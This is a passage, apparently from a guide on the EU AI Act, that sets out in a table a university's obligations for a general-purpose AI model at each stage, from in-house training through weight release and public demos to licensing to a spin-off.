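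CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical dialogue with companies and expects to use its formal powers when dialogue isn't enough. The Office would therefore probably write to a university long before fining it.

The table assumes that no research exclusion applies beyond the first two stages. The last column matters only if the model is general-purpose.

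| Stage | Placed on the market or put into service? | Marks on output | Duties for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing in-house | No | None | None |
| Sharing with a partner for research only | No | None | None |
| Using the generator in-house for other purposes | Generator put into service | University | None, unless the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights |
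| Posting bare weights | On the Commission's list of examples, but doubtful for a one-off academic release | None | Copyright policy and training summary, plus documentation if the licence doesn't qualify as open-source |
| Posting fine-tuned weights, up to a third of the original compute | No new model | None | Normally none |
| Posting fine-tuned weights, more than a third | As for bare weights | None | As for bare weights, but only for the modification |
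| Hosting a public demo | Very probably put into service | University | If the model is the university's own, all four under recital 97, or two if it also releases the weights under a qualifying licence |
| Licensing to a spin-off | Yes | Spin-off, for its product | University, or the spin-off if it commissioned the model and releases it under its own name |
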